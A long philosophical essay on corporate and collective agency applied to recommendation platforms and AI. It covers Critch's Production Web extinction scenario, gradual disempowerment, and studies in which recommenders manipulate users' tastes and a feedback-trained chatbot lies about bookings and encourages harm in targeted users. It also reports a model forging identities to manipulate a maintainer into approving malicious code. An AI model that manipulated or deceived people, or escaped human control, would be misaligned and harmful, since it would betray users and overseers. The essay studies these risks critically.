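The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez has argued for the individualist view since the 1980s. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, calls his case the strongest sustained objection to corporate agency. Velasquez holds that corporate acts always originate in the corporation's members. He admits that the corporation shapes their intentions as well as carrying them out.

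Velasquez (2003), in *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, also distinguishes a person's intentions, which are intrinsic because they literally exist in a conscious mind, from a company's, which are only "as if" intentions. The phrase can describe by analogy, as when a plumber says that water is trying to get out, or prescribe, as when a legislature tells courts to treat a company as though it had intentions. Velasquez accuses his opponents of an error related to the fallacy of division, the assumption that whatever is true of a whole is true of each part. No single worker lays a mile of railway track in a day, for example, but it doesn't follow that something other than the workers laid it.

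The point about consciousness is weaker than it looks, because someone who defines agents by their goals and representations can grant that companies feel nothing and still count them as agents. The kitchen robot presumably has no conscious mind either, so its goals would also be "as if" goals. The claim about where corporate acts begin is harder to answer.

Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) develop that claim in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, granting for argument's sake that companies have beliefs and intentions. They argue that a company can act only through its members, so it cannot refuse what the members make it do. They compare the company to a person whose brain an evil neuroscientist has altered so that he must commit a crime.

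Bhargava and Velasquez also argue that wanting an outcome is not the same as bringing it about. In their example, a mafia boss is planning to kill a rival at a wedding, but the toddler he is holding mistakes a loaded gun for a toy and shoots the rival first. The boss wanted the death, but his intention did not cause it. Unless someone can explain how a company's intention causes what an employee does, they say, theories of corporate agency describe only a "corporation in a vat", which has attitudes but does not act.

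A reply can draw on *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2025), which holds that one condition for free will is that an agent's beliefs and goals be the difference-making causes of its actions. In a company whose managers have set a watch-time target for a feed, the engineers would have launched different changes if the target had been survey satisfaction instead. If another engineer had held the same post, the changes would probably have been much the same. The target therefore makes more difference to the feed than which engineer holds the post, and so something the company has adopted is a cause of what an employee does.

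Bhargava and Velasquez also reply that it misuses the word "order" to say that a company orders its members to do something when those same members produced the order. That seems right for a firm of three partners, but in a company with tens of thousands of staff, the engineer who receives a target usually had no part in choosing it. A few executives did choose it, however, so the individualist can still say that those executives are the agents and everyone else is carrying out their wishes.

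### People at every step of the algorithm

Velasquez argues from what intentions are, while the anthropologist Nick Seaver draws on fieldwork with the people who build recommendation software. His *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* describes Brad, an engineer on a six-person team at a music company called Whisper, whose software generates endless playlists from a song or an artist. Brad decides whether a new version works by listening to it. If he likes it, a teammate listens, then the rest of the team and their product manager, then the whole company and small groups of users who do not know they are testing it. If those users listen less, the product manager withdraws the change.

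Seaver concludes that people's choices hold such systems together at every point, and that anyone who cannot find a human in the loop should "look for a bigger loop". His other main case is Google Photos, which in 2015 labelled a picture of the programmer Jacky Alciné and a friend, both African American, as "gorillas". A Google manager replied to Alciné within hours, and the label was gone by the next day. According to a later report in *Wired*, engineers had stopped the software from labelling most non-human primates. Seaver says nobody could explain that change by treating the algorithm as autonomous.

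Seaver's fieldwork is strong evidence against the idea that the software runs itself, but weaker evidence against List and Pettit, who also think that a group acts only through its members. If anything, Seaver explains software by how its makers are organised. He starts from Conway's Law, a programmers' saying that a software system takes the shape of the organisation that built it, so four groups working on a compiler will produce one with four stages. He also rejects the idea that racism requires intentionally racist individuals. A strict individualist could use his fieldwork but would have to disagree with him on that last point.

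Some of the steps that Seaver saw people perform are now automatic, as in YouTube's experiments. The bigger loop still includes the engineers who set the metrics and review the results. But checking a few numbers at the end of a hundred experiments involves them less closely than listening to every version of a playlist would, and they may not have chosen the particular change that results.

### Pettit's answer to the charge of fiction

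Pettit responded to views like these in a 2014 paper, *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*. The title lists the ways a group agent might be unreal, and each needs a different answer.

An expressive fiction is a metaphor, such as talk of what the bond market wants. Velasquez's descriptive "as if" intentions are expressive fictions. A company differs from the bond market because its staff check its judgments for conflicts and correct any they find, as its partners and creditors expect.

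If a company's agency is a pragmatic fiction, the agency belongs to the person or people whose voice counts as the group's. Thomas Hobbes held that a crowd becomes one person when its members authorise a representative to speak for them, and that an assembly could do this by majority vote. The executives' case is a problem for the majority version, because majority votes can contradict each other, but not for a company with a single ruler.

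A theoretical fiction is a convenience that a complete theory of society could drop. Moen's doubts are about whether the company is a fiction in this sense, and the executives' votes do least to answer them, since anyone who knows the votes and the procedure can derive the launch without mentioning the company's opinion. A defender of Pettit could reply that the company's position helps to explain what people do afterwards. B voted against the launch, but next week she has to plan her team's work on the basis that the company has approved it. An individualist will say that only B's belief about the company's position explains what she does, just as children's belief in Santa Claus explains why they behave better in December even though he isn't real.

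Comparing companies to Santa Claus is a little unfair to them, because a company's policy changes when its tests come out badly, whereas nothing that happens in the world changes what Santa Claus wants. But people make those changes, so the dispute is still about whether describing the people leaves anything out.

List's 2025 paper quotes a passage from Dennett about the human body, which consists of about a hundred trillion cells, none of which has a mind. Nobody concludes from this that only the cells act, so the fact that a company consists of people cannot prove that only the people act. Unlike cells, however, employees have beliefs and goals that can explain what the company does without treating it as an agent. The individualists' case depends on this difference and is strongest for small firms, where one can actually state that explanation.

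### When some of the staff are AI systems

List suggests that group agents are a kind of artificial intelligence, with people and procedures as the hardware. On this view, an agent's hardware can be biological, as in an animal, electronic, as in a robot, or social, as in a company. A platform that hands its experiments over to AI agents would be changing some of its hardware, possibly without changing its goals. When List wrote this in 2021, he thought that AI as flexible as human intelligence was not yet a reality. In his 2025 paper, he says that it increasingly is.

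List acknowledges that the parallel is imperfect. The attitudes of a company's members make up the company's attitudes, whereas an AI system's designers only help to cause what the system does, much as parents influence a child who grows up to make her own decisions. Bhargava and Velasquez illustrate the same difference with a racist programmer who writes software to approve mortgages. If he later abandons his racist beliefs, the software goes on discriminating, but if every member of a racist organisation abandoned such beliefs, they would start to remove its racist policies. Bhargava and Velasquez conclude that we cannot use theories of corporate responsibility to determine whether AI systems are responsible for anything.

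Delegation makes this contrast less clear. Once a lender relies on such software, the discrimination will continue until someone retrains or replaces the program, even if all the staff change their minds. A company that delegates its decisions therefore loses some of the dependence on its members that individualists emphasise.

In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox discusses groups that have both humans and AI agents as members. He imagines a future Boeing with AI engineers, managers and quality inspectors. He doubts that the human part of such a company would always be an agent, as it would have to be if it were the real group agent. A company's left-handed employees are not a group agent, because they have no goals as a body and coordinate only within the larger organisation. Replacing all the right-handed employees with AI systems would not make the left-handed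 ones an agent. In that case, the mixed group might be the only group agent.

Storrs-Fox keeps this apart from the question of blame. He thinks that current AI systems, like dogs, have no grasp of moral matters, and that a mixed group is culpable for an action only if its human members are in a position to bring their own moral grasp to bear on it. A future Boeing could therefore be an agent and still not be blameworthy for something its AI inspectors did. (List's own concern is with the "responsibility gaps" this can leave, and he would have regulators permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can act morally or someone else takes on the liability.)

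Philosophers are still working out what membership of a group agent requires. One of the two themes of *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a 2025 workshop held at Oxford by the Institute for Ethics in AI, was whether AI systems could be members. The programme gives the subtitle of Kendy Hess's keynote as "Organizational Structure as AI Technology", which reverses List's comparison.

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025) proposes that humans and machines form a collective agent if their goals align, their functions complement each other and their interaction is stable, even without shared consciousness. These criteria can be applied to a platform. An obvious worry is "cognitive bloat". If everything that helps an agent think is part of it, the agent soon includes every notebook and search engine it uses.

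YouTube's engineers and AI agents seem to satisfy all the criteria. The engineers wrote the metrics that the agents pursue, each side does work the other does not, and they repeat the same cycle. Viewers also complement the software, and many return every day, but those who want to be entertained quickly do not share its goal of watch time. The criteria would therefore leave most viewers outside the agent, which is close to where List and Pettit put the boundary.

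Membership also doesn't make everything an AI system does an act of the company. Fourie discusses a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, created several fake identities and tried to manipulate a software maintainer into approving malicious code. Fourie treats the deception as an unprogrammed means to the model's assigned goal. If a human contractor had done this, we would ask whether it was part of the job. On List and Pettit's account, a group acts when its members carry out its judgments and goals. Neither Anthropic nor the institute had adopted a policy of deceiving maintainers, so it is hard to call the deception an act of either organisation, even if both are agents.

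## The view that it is a self-sustaining process and not an agent

Suppose a platform replaced its managers, then its engineers, then its ranking software, and its feed kept changing in the same direction. List and Pettit could explain this by a goal that belongs to the company and outlasts its staff. A simpler explanation is that platforms compete for viewers' time, so anyone who takes over a feed soon finds that the same kinds of change win more of it. On this view, competition sets the direction whether or not anyone has that direction as a goal, so it is a mistake to look for an agent behind the feed.

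Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, developed this idea with help from Thomas Krendl Gilbert in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process tends to reach the same outcome whichever agents carry out its steps. Critch was writing about how AI might lead to human extinction without any one person, company or machine causing it, so most of his examples involve much higher stakes than a video feed.

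### A group walking to a restaurant

His smallest example is a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one of them, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The people in front choose the way and the rest follow, but different people are in front at different times, so the roles of leader and follower aren't tied to particular people. Gilbert, commenting as tkgilbert, uses markets to explain "agent-agnostic", which he applies to cases where roles, such as producer and consumer, explain the major decisions better than the particular agents do. To predict such a process, one would ask whether there is a monopoly, whether unions exist and where regulation fits in, before asking what any one firm is likely to do.

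Critch points out that if you want to keep one friend away from the restaurant, it is sometimes easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk her into leaving the group. Similarly, it might be easier to get every video platform to drop autoplay at once than to persuade one to go first and lose viewers to the others.

The example is misleading in one respect, because every walker wants to reach the restaurant and so the process ends where its members intended. The same is true of List's striking workers. It is much harder to show that a process can reliably reach an end that none of its members wants.

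### The Production Web

Critch illustrates that claim mainly with a story called the Production Web. Researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Software firms use it to build management assistants, and managers find that the assistants can manage their staff for them. Companies that don't adopt the software fall behind. Heavily automated companies in construction, utilities and other industries begin trading with one another, and together they soon need nothing from anyone else. Software and robots replace nearly all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

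The companies switch to digital currencies, so auditors lose the paper trail. They also sell people many goods at very low prices, which makes it hard to challenge them under antitrust rules based on harm to consumers. By the time people agree that the companies are pursuing something incompatible with human survival, they depend on them too much to shut them down. Eventually people run out of farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need.

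Critch then retells the story with the roles changed. In one version, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate themselves instead of losing the companies' business, and governments demand detailed reports on what the companies are doing. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so the stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Humans die out in every version. Critch also tells two shorter stories about war, in which two countries promise to answer any attack with annihilation and one country's detection system malfunctions. Everyone dies whether a computer or an obedient officer launches the weapons.

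These stories illustrate what robustness would mean, but they are not evidence for it, because Critch wrote every version and gave them all the same ending. Evidence would have to come from many real or simulated cases in which different agents took the steps. For recommendation loops, the closest match is a set of simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, which did not all end the same way.

### Why Critch does not call it an agent

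Critch thinks a robust process probably has a control loop behind it. In the Production Web, the control loop is competitive pressure. Companies that produce slowly, for whatever reason, lose business to faster ones. This lets him predict that automation will continue without predicting whose job will go first. He still declines to call the process an agent, because he thinks the label would confuse more than it would help. He advises looking for control loops that are not inside any of the people, companies or machines we usually tell stories about.

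For readers who do want to speak of agents, he offers an informal definition. It uses the idea of a Cartesian boundary, the line between an agent and its environment. A robust process that runs on "host" agents is itself an agent if it meets two conditions:

- its boundary cuts across the boundaries of its hosts, and
- it tends to keep functioning when someone interferes with it at the level of one host.

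A video feed's loop would probably qualify, because it takes in a viewer's clicks and an engineer's working hours but not the rest of their lives, and it continues if the viewer quits or the engineer resigns. But the coffee market would qualify for much the same reasons. The definition doesn't require the process to represent anything, so it is closer to Cristianini and colleagues' idea of an agent than to List's. Critch recommends against using it when reading his post.

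Critch leaves agents out for practical reasons. If the Production Web came about, it would be true both that many agents each played a significant part in it and that competition to produce more had gradually excluded people from control. He compares these accounts to chemistry and biology, which describe the same body without contradicting each other.

Someone who focuses on the agents will try to give each of them a strong preference against pushing people aside, while someone who focuses on the process will try to reduce competitive pressure and introduce ways of interacting that reward cooperation. Critch considers both kinds of remedy valuable and arguably necessary, though he admits that researchers don't yet know what level of competition is tolerable. Gilbert suggests that certain market failures might warrant new grounds for antitrust enforcement against AI firms.

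Some of these processes may also be worth encouraging. Critch endorses a proposal for something like a market in regulation, where competing solutions to AI risks would help oversight keep pace with the technology. If it worked, it would protect the public whichever regulators took part.

### An invented example with 200 experiments

An invented example shows how a feed could keep getting worse for its viewers, and seem to undo a reform, without any agent aiming at either result. A platform runs 200 experiments, each testing one change that affects both engagement and viewers' welfare. The two effects are normally distributed around zero, and each is measured in its own standard deviations. Their correlation is −0.3, so a change that raises engagement by one standard deviation lowers welfare by 0.3 standard deviations on average. The staff measure only engagement, and they ship the half of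 the changes that raise it.

The average of the positive half of a standard normal distribution is √(2/π), or about 0.8. The 100 shipped changes therefore add up to

engagement: 100 × 0.8 ≈ +80

welfare: 100 × 0.8 × (−0.3) ≈ −24

Now a new manager imposes a reform that lowers engagement by 5 and raises welfare by 5. Each later change that the staff ship raises engagement by about 0.8, so about 6 changes restore engagement to its level before the reform. Each change also lowers welfare by about 0.24, so after about 21 changes the viewers are no better off than before the reform. A platform that ran a hundred experiments a week, as the YouTube team now does, and shipped half of them would make those 21 changes in about three days.

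Nothing in the process represents a goal of undoing the reform or returning to the old level of engagement, though the manager might suspect sabotage. Each decision is only a comparison of two numbers. The totals would be about the same even if the staff were different people every week, with different reasons for following the shipping rule.

This isn't a control loop either, because the staff ship changes at the same rate as they would have without the reform, whereas the thermostat responds to the open window. Without the reform, the same 21 changes would have left viewers 5 worse off than at the start, instead of level. So the reform still provides its full benefit, but continued drift has offset it. A before-and-after comparison cannot distinguish this drift from real resistance, which would require comparing the platform with a similar one that had no reform.

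In this example, changing the rule has more effect than changing the staff. Suppose the platform also measured welfare, and shipped a change whenever its effects on engagement and welfare added up to more than zero. It would still ship about 100 changes, and would gain about 47 units each of engagement and welfare. But a rival that kept the old rule would gain 80 units of engagement. If viewers' time goes to the more engaging platform, the one with the better rule will shrink, and its managers will be under pressure to change back. Critch therefore expects remedies aimed at one company to fail.

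The example depends heavily on the negative correlation, which is made up. With a positive correlation, the same rule would make viewers better off without anyone intending it.

It also assumes that someone chose the rule, and that person may well have wanted more engagement. If instead many small platforms changed their feeds at random and measured nothing, and viewers drifted towards the more engaging ones until the others closed, the surviving feeds would be engaging even though nobody had chosen engagement as a goal.

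### How a process can have an end that nobody wants

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubted that the Production Web makes sense as a story about well-behaved machines. The companies in it more or less maximise production, and he asked how that goal is put into practice if none of the people or machines involved cares about it. If every machine is trying to benefit its company's shareholders, he could not see at what point the shareholders stop benefiting. A machine that served them would notice that they were running out of air and spend the company's money on air.

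Christiano agreed that competition makes companies produce and invest a great deal. But he thought this was little evidence of how the proceeds would be used, since people also work and save hard to have things they want later. He also did not think that those who care only about growth would win quickly. If everyone else saves 99% of their income and you save 95%, spending the rest on living well, he estimated that your share of the economy would fall by about half by the time it had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the savings rate, the fall is closer to a third, which strengthens his argument.

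Critch replied that the story is about failed bargaining. At first the automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells it to stop holding them, even after it warns that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely. All the boards would prefer that every company kept the meetings, but they never manage to agree on this, partly because antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to.

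In an invented example, two companies each earn 3 if both boards keep the meetings and 2 if neither does. If only one board drops them, its company earns 4 and the other earns 1. Each board does better by dropping the meetings whatever the other does, so both drop them and earn 2 instead of 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it shows how a process can lead to an outcome that none of its members wants.

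It doesn't fully answer Christiano, because both companies still earn 2 for their owners. For this to lead to extinction, the losses would have to keep growing while the machines stayed more or less loyal. Critch thinks they could, because he treats loyalty as a matter of degree and expects small shortfalls to add up over many decisions. Christiano replied that a machine that keeps its board content from day to day while moving further from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. He would fix the machine, while Critch would work on the bargaining because he expects companies to put plenty of effort into making their machines obedient anyway.

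Carl Shulman, who took Christiano's side, added that a handful of governments could force a slowdown, and that honest AI advisers would tell those governments they were about to die. In 2021 Critch estimated at least a 10% chance that a race of this kind between two or more cultures would cause extinction this century, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single AI system or group.

Christiano's puzzle is less troubling for a video feed than for the Production Web. He wanted to know how shareholders could lose out to machines built to serve them. With a feed, the viewers are the ones who may lose out, and the company's metric is written down, so it is clear how the software comes to optimize for something other than viewers' welfare.

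### Explaining something by its effects

Christiano was asking for something that philosophers of social science had argued about decades earlier. Marxists often gave functional explanations, which explain something by its beneficial effects. They explained an institution by what it did for capitalism, without saying how its usefulness had brought it about. Jon Elster and G. A. Cohen, two philosophers sympathetic to Marx, disagreed about when such explanations are legitimate. Roemer's collection *Analytical Marxism* (1986) contains essays by both.

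Elster criticizes a Marxist explanation of labour-saving machinery. When wages rise, inventions tend to save labour, which reduces the demand for workers and holds wages down. Marxists said this happened because it was in the interest of capital. Elster objects that capital has no "eyes that see and hands that move". There are only individual capitalists, and nobody had suggested that they met and decided what sort of machine to develop.

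A practice's useful effect may also be an accident, or a third factor may cause both the practice and its usefulness. Elster takes an example from the historian Paul Veyne. Subjects in the ancient world resigned themselves to being ruled, which suited their rulers. Severe inequality both produced this resignation and made it useful. Resignation would therefore appear wherever it helped the rulers, but its usefulness to them would not explain why it existed.

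So Elster asks for the feedback loop, the steps by which a practice's effects at one time keep it going later. In his example, a regime prospers when talented people from the exploited class rise into the ruling class. Prosperity creates more openings and makes the regime seem legitimate, so people try to get ahead individually instead of rebelling, and more of them rise. By 1986 he accepted that a functional explanation could in principle be sound without the complete loop, but he still thought looking for the loop was the only workable way to do research.

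Cohen thinks we can know why something happened before we know how. Suppose factories in some industries grow when growth would make production cheaper, and not otherwise. It is then reasonable to think they grow because growth makes production cheaper, even though we may not yet know whether managers planned it or small factories went out of business.

Cohen also insists that having a useful effect is not enough to explain why something exists. He imagines ten communities that are falling apart because they have no religion. A prophet visits them all, but only one accepts his teaching, because its people like his looks. That community survives and the other nine perish. The survivors needed a religion, but that need does not explain why they have one.

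Elster's best reply is that the important cases are too rare for Cohen's method, which needs many instances in which something appears when it would be useful and doesn't appear when it wouldn't be. Capitalism, for example, arose only once. This is a serious problem for the Production Web, which hasn't happened at all, so Critch has to supply a mechanism. The method is much better suited to a platform that runs thousands of experiments. Someone with access to the platform's records could check, across different teams and years, whether changes survive when and only when they raise engagement, without first finding out who made each decision.

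Elster himself made an exception for competition between firms, according to *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004), a set of seminar notes with comments by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright. Firms with more profitable features have a better chance of surviving, much as in natural selection. Wright adds that this selection still works through the choices of owners, managers and buyers, but that nobody has to have chosen the winning features with the aim of making money. Critch relies on the same mechanism, and so does the example of small platforms that change their feeds at random.

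Outside such cases, Elster doubts the comparison with natural selection, because society usually changes faster than institutions can adapt. This objection is weaker for feeds, where platforms can run rapid experiments, at least for features that they can test in a week.

A mechanism of this kind may support functional explanation instead of replacing it. Schwartz, in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, argues that Elster's own demand for mechanisms supports functional explanation better than Cohen's appeal to general laws does. In the example of the 200 experiments, the mechanism is the shipping rule, which makes it correct to say that the feed contains its new features because they raise engagement. Most of them also lower welfare, but that is a by-product, like the carbon dioxide from New York's buses, and doesn't explain why the feed contains them.

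### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of argument from companies to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states could stop serving people even if no AI system ever plots against anyone. It uses "alignment" to mean how well a system gives people what they want, and applies the term to institutions as well as machines.

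Institutions serve people partly because people steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to do the work, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need matters more than we notice, because we have never seen a society without it. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. Armies need soldiers who are willing to obey. Governments need taxpayers, and governments that live on oil revenue instead tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less.

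If AI systems do the work more cheaply, people are no longer needed to do it. Companies that require human oversight lose out to companies that don't, and states that keep people in charge of their defence fall behind their rivals. A government that taxes the profits of AI has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Culture changes too, because software can already test and refine content to hold people's attention, and AI systems could do this much faster than audiences learn to resist it.

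Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to restrain another may only move the problem. If the state taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, those people will depend for their income on a state that no longer relies on their taxes. Companies can also use their growing wealth to influence the laws meant to restrain them.

Companies that build AI already have a reason to oppose some regulation, states already have a reason to compete in AI research, and some people with AI companions want others to stop disapproving, so none of this needs a conspiracy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the drift can continue even while every AI system follows its instructions. They cite a later version of the Production Web, from a 2023 taxonomy of AI risks by Critch and Stuart Russell, as a description of the same danger.

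This partly answers Christiano's objection. Institutions neglect people once they have no reason to look after them, even if nobody pursues production for its own sake. But it doesn't explain why people with loyal AI advisers would fail to foresee this neglect and agree to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that pressure in one part of society weakens the defences in the others, which is plausible but hard to quantify.

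Their account also implies that a process with no agent in charge can produce one. In its most extreme version, a state no longer needs its population and pursues its own survival and power, treating people as a threat. Such a state would meet List's conditions for a group agent.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. He objects that people in their scenarios hardly react. Both papers, he says, include feedback that worsens the risks but leave out feedback that would limit them.

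People decide what a new technology means for them, and they organise for or against it. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly over the use of AI, and other protesters have gone on hunger strike or tried to spoil training data. Jedlička also cites research on reactance, the urge to restore a freedom that feels threatened. If AI systems start to look after people in ways that feel controlling, some people will become attached to them and others will rebel.

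He also doubts that every society would follow the same path. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States does, and China's government controls both the technology and what people may say about it. Small events can also have lasting effects. The American Civil War helped settle the width of the country's railway tracks, because the winning side's gauge displaced more than twenty others. If AI develops like that, who acts and when matters a good deal, and the process is less agent-agnostic than Critch supposes.

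Jedlička's term "social singularity" means a break in social life that people bring about because they expect AI to surpass them. They might react strongly enough to change or stop the technology before it does, in which case the prediction would be self-defeating.

His criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask directly whether people would notice and coordinate, and discuss ways to strengthen human influence. But they say much more about why resistance would fail than about how it might start or succeed. Jedlička's history doesn't settle the matter. The machine-breakers show that people resist, but he acknowledges that their direct impact was often short-lived. A process that carried on despite riots would be a good example of what Critch means by robust. Jedlička also grants that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt, and that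 a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order.

His point about missing feedback applies to the invented platform too. Its viewers' welfare keeps falling because nobody reacts to the decline. Suppose instead that viewers who feel worse tend to leave after a few months. Staff who ran week-long experiments would miss this and keep shipping the same changes, but a year-long experiment would record it as lost engagement, and many of the harmful changes would fail the test. The platform could then stop harming its viewers even if nobody there had decided to care about their welfare.

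## The view that the agency lies in the trained model

A feed can also keep moving in one direction because the model that ranks it has learned to push it that way. On this view, a platform's apparent purpose is a policy inside one trained model. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each situation, and training can produce one that nobody wrote. For example, a chess program trained only on wins and losses may learn to give up a pawn for a better position.

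A recommender might learn to do something similar with its users. If training rewards it for everything a person watches over several months, it may show her things she doesn't much like now because they will make her easier to please later. This could happen without the engineers ever meaning to change anyone's tastes. Such a model would be a better candidate for an agent than a platform and its users together, because it would have a goal, estimates of how each person will react, and different ways of handling different people.

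### Giving up a click now to earn more later

Whether a model can gain by changing someone's tastes depends on how far into the future its training counts results. Suppose a feed shows a user two videos. She clicks on half of the gardening videos and a fifth of the angry political ones. But once a political video has appeared in her feed, even if she didn't click on it, she develops a taste for them and clicks on nine out of ten. Her interest in gardening stays the same.

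| Videos shown | Expected clicks on the first | Expected clicks on the second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gardening, gardening | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Politics, politics | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| One of each, in either order | 0.5 or 0.2 | 0.2 or 0.5 | 0.7 |

A model trained only on the next click compares 0.5 with 0.2 and shows gardening. Her tastes haven't changed, so it shows gardening again. A model trained on the total shows politics twice, because it gives up 0.3 of a click now and gains 0.4 later. If a click on the second video counts for a fraction γ of a click on the first, politics wins when

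0.2 + 0.9γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ, which means γ > 0.75.

Training on the next click is equivalent to setting γ to 0, so the model gets no reward for changing her tastes, however many clicks that would add later. When later clicks also count, the incentive to change her tastes grows quickly with the length of the visit. Over ten videos that all count equally, politics gets 8.3 clicks and gardening gets 5.

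The next-click model can still affect her. If she comes across a political video by accident and starts clicking on political videos more often than on gardening ones, the model will show her more of them. It has no incentive to cause this change, but it will follow it and may reinforce it.

None of this arithmetic shows that the change is bad. If we replace angry politics with classical music, the long-run model behaves like a good teacher. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes this point with the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one he sees scores −100, but it also turns him into someone who likes them, so each later one scores +100. Over more than two steps, a system that maximizes the sum of his reactions as they happen will always convert him. Bob would have objected to this beforehand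 but approves of it afterward. The paper compares eight ways of defining what it means to serve a person whose preferences change. Each either rewards some influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that the system should often do nothing.

### Early experiments with simulated users

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, pointed out that a model can improve its predictions either by getting better at predicting people or by changing which people it has to predict, for instance by driving away the unpredictable ones. In their terms, an incentive is present if some behaviour would improve the model's performance, hidden if the model would not learn that behaviour even with plenty of training, and pursued if the model behaves that way.

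They tested whether short-sighted training keeps the incentive hidden. In their simplest game, a learner chooses at each step whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers the current reward by ½ and raises the next one by 1. A learner that maximizes only the current reward should therefore never cooperate, and ordinary short-sighted learners almost never did.

The result changed when Krueger and colleagues trained many such learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. A learner that habitually cooperates scores 0 per step and one that habitually doesn't scores −½, so selection favoured cooperators. In large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating, even though each still trained only on its current reward. Q-learning, a common training method, sometimes failed even without selection, cooperating 80 to 90% of the time in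 three of five runs. This happened because, when a learner mostly repeats its previous action, cooperating tends to coincide with good rewards.

In a simulated news site, selection improved the recommenders' accuracy sooner but made users' interests change more and faster. As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier actions. This worked in the simple games but not on the news site.

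Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a learner that does look ahead. "User tampering" is their term for a recommender changing a user's opinions to increase long-term engagement. Their simulated feed made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Based on research into real social media users, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that seeing articles from the opposing side made users more partisan.

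The learner discovered a strategy with roughly three stages. With left-wing users, it spent the first quarter of the session inferring their preferences. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more left-wing. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not shift the centrist's opinions.

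A much simpler recommender, which chose the first ten articles at random and then stuck to the most popular source, earned about as many clicks. The tampering may therefore have added few clicks, which makes it more worrying that the learner settled on it every time. But the comparison is imperfect, because some of the random articles also came from the opposing side and would have polarized the users by accident.

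*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared long-run and short-sighted training. Total engagement was 7.49 for the long-run recommender and 5.71 for the short-sighted one. Scored by the tastes users had started with, the same choices totalled −0.08 for the long-run recommender and 1.99 for the short-sighted one. So the long-run recommender had engaged people with things they would originally have got nothing out of. The short-sighted one moved tastes in the same direction, but less. A penalty for moving people too far from their original tastes, or from where their tastes would have gone with random recommendations, reduced the long-run recommender's engagement to 5.28 and raised its score by the original tastes to 6.21.

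All three studies used simulated users whose tastes the recommender could change. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting in which a system that optimizes for the long run would act on its incentive to change users' tastes. The studies therefore show that a model can learn to change people when this is possible and improves the model's score, but not how often these conditions hold on a real platform.

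### Chatbots trained on thumbs up and thumbs down

A chatbot has more ways to influence a person than a feed does, since it can write anything. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that had already had safety training, and trained it further on the reactions of simulated users. In each round, the chatbot talked with users played by another language model, which also rated the conversations. The researchers then trained the chatbot on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They used about 128,000 opening prompts in four kinds of situation.

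Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In conversations resembling therapy, the chatbot learned to encourage drug use, theft or violence in users who wanted encouragement. When its booking tool failed, it learned to tell users their tickets were booked. It also played down the risks of things users were thinking of trying, and agreed with political opinions, however extreme.

A second experiment is more informative because only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations rewarded bad advice. If all of them had, it would be unsurprising that the model learned to please them. The chatbot learned to recognize the 2% from what they revealed about themselves, and it encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. The researchers then showed the trained model two messages that differed only in the user's character, and it gave good advice in one case and harmful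 advice in the other. They didn't retrain the model in between, so the difference must come from a policy it had already learned.

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more, but in the booking task the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead of lying to them. The trained models often passed standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

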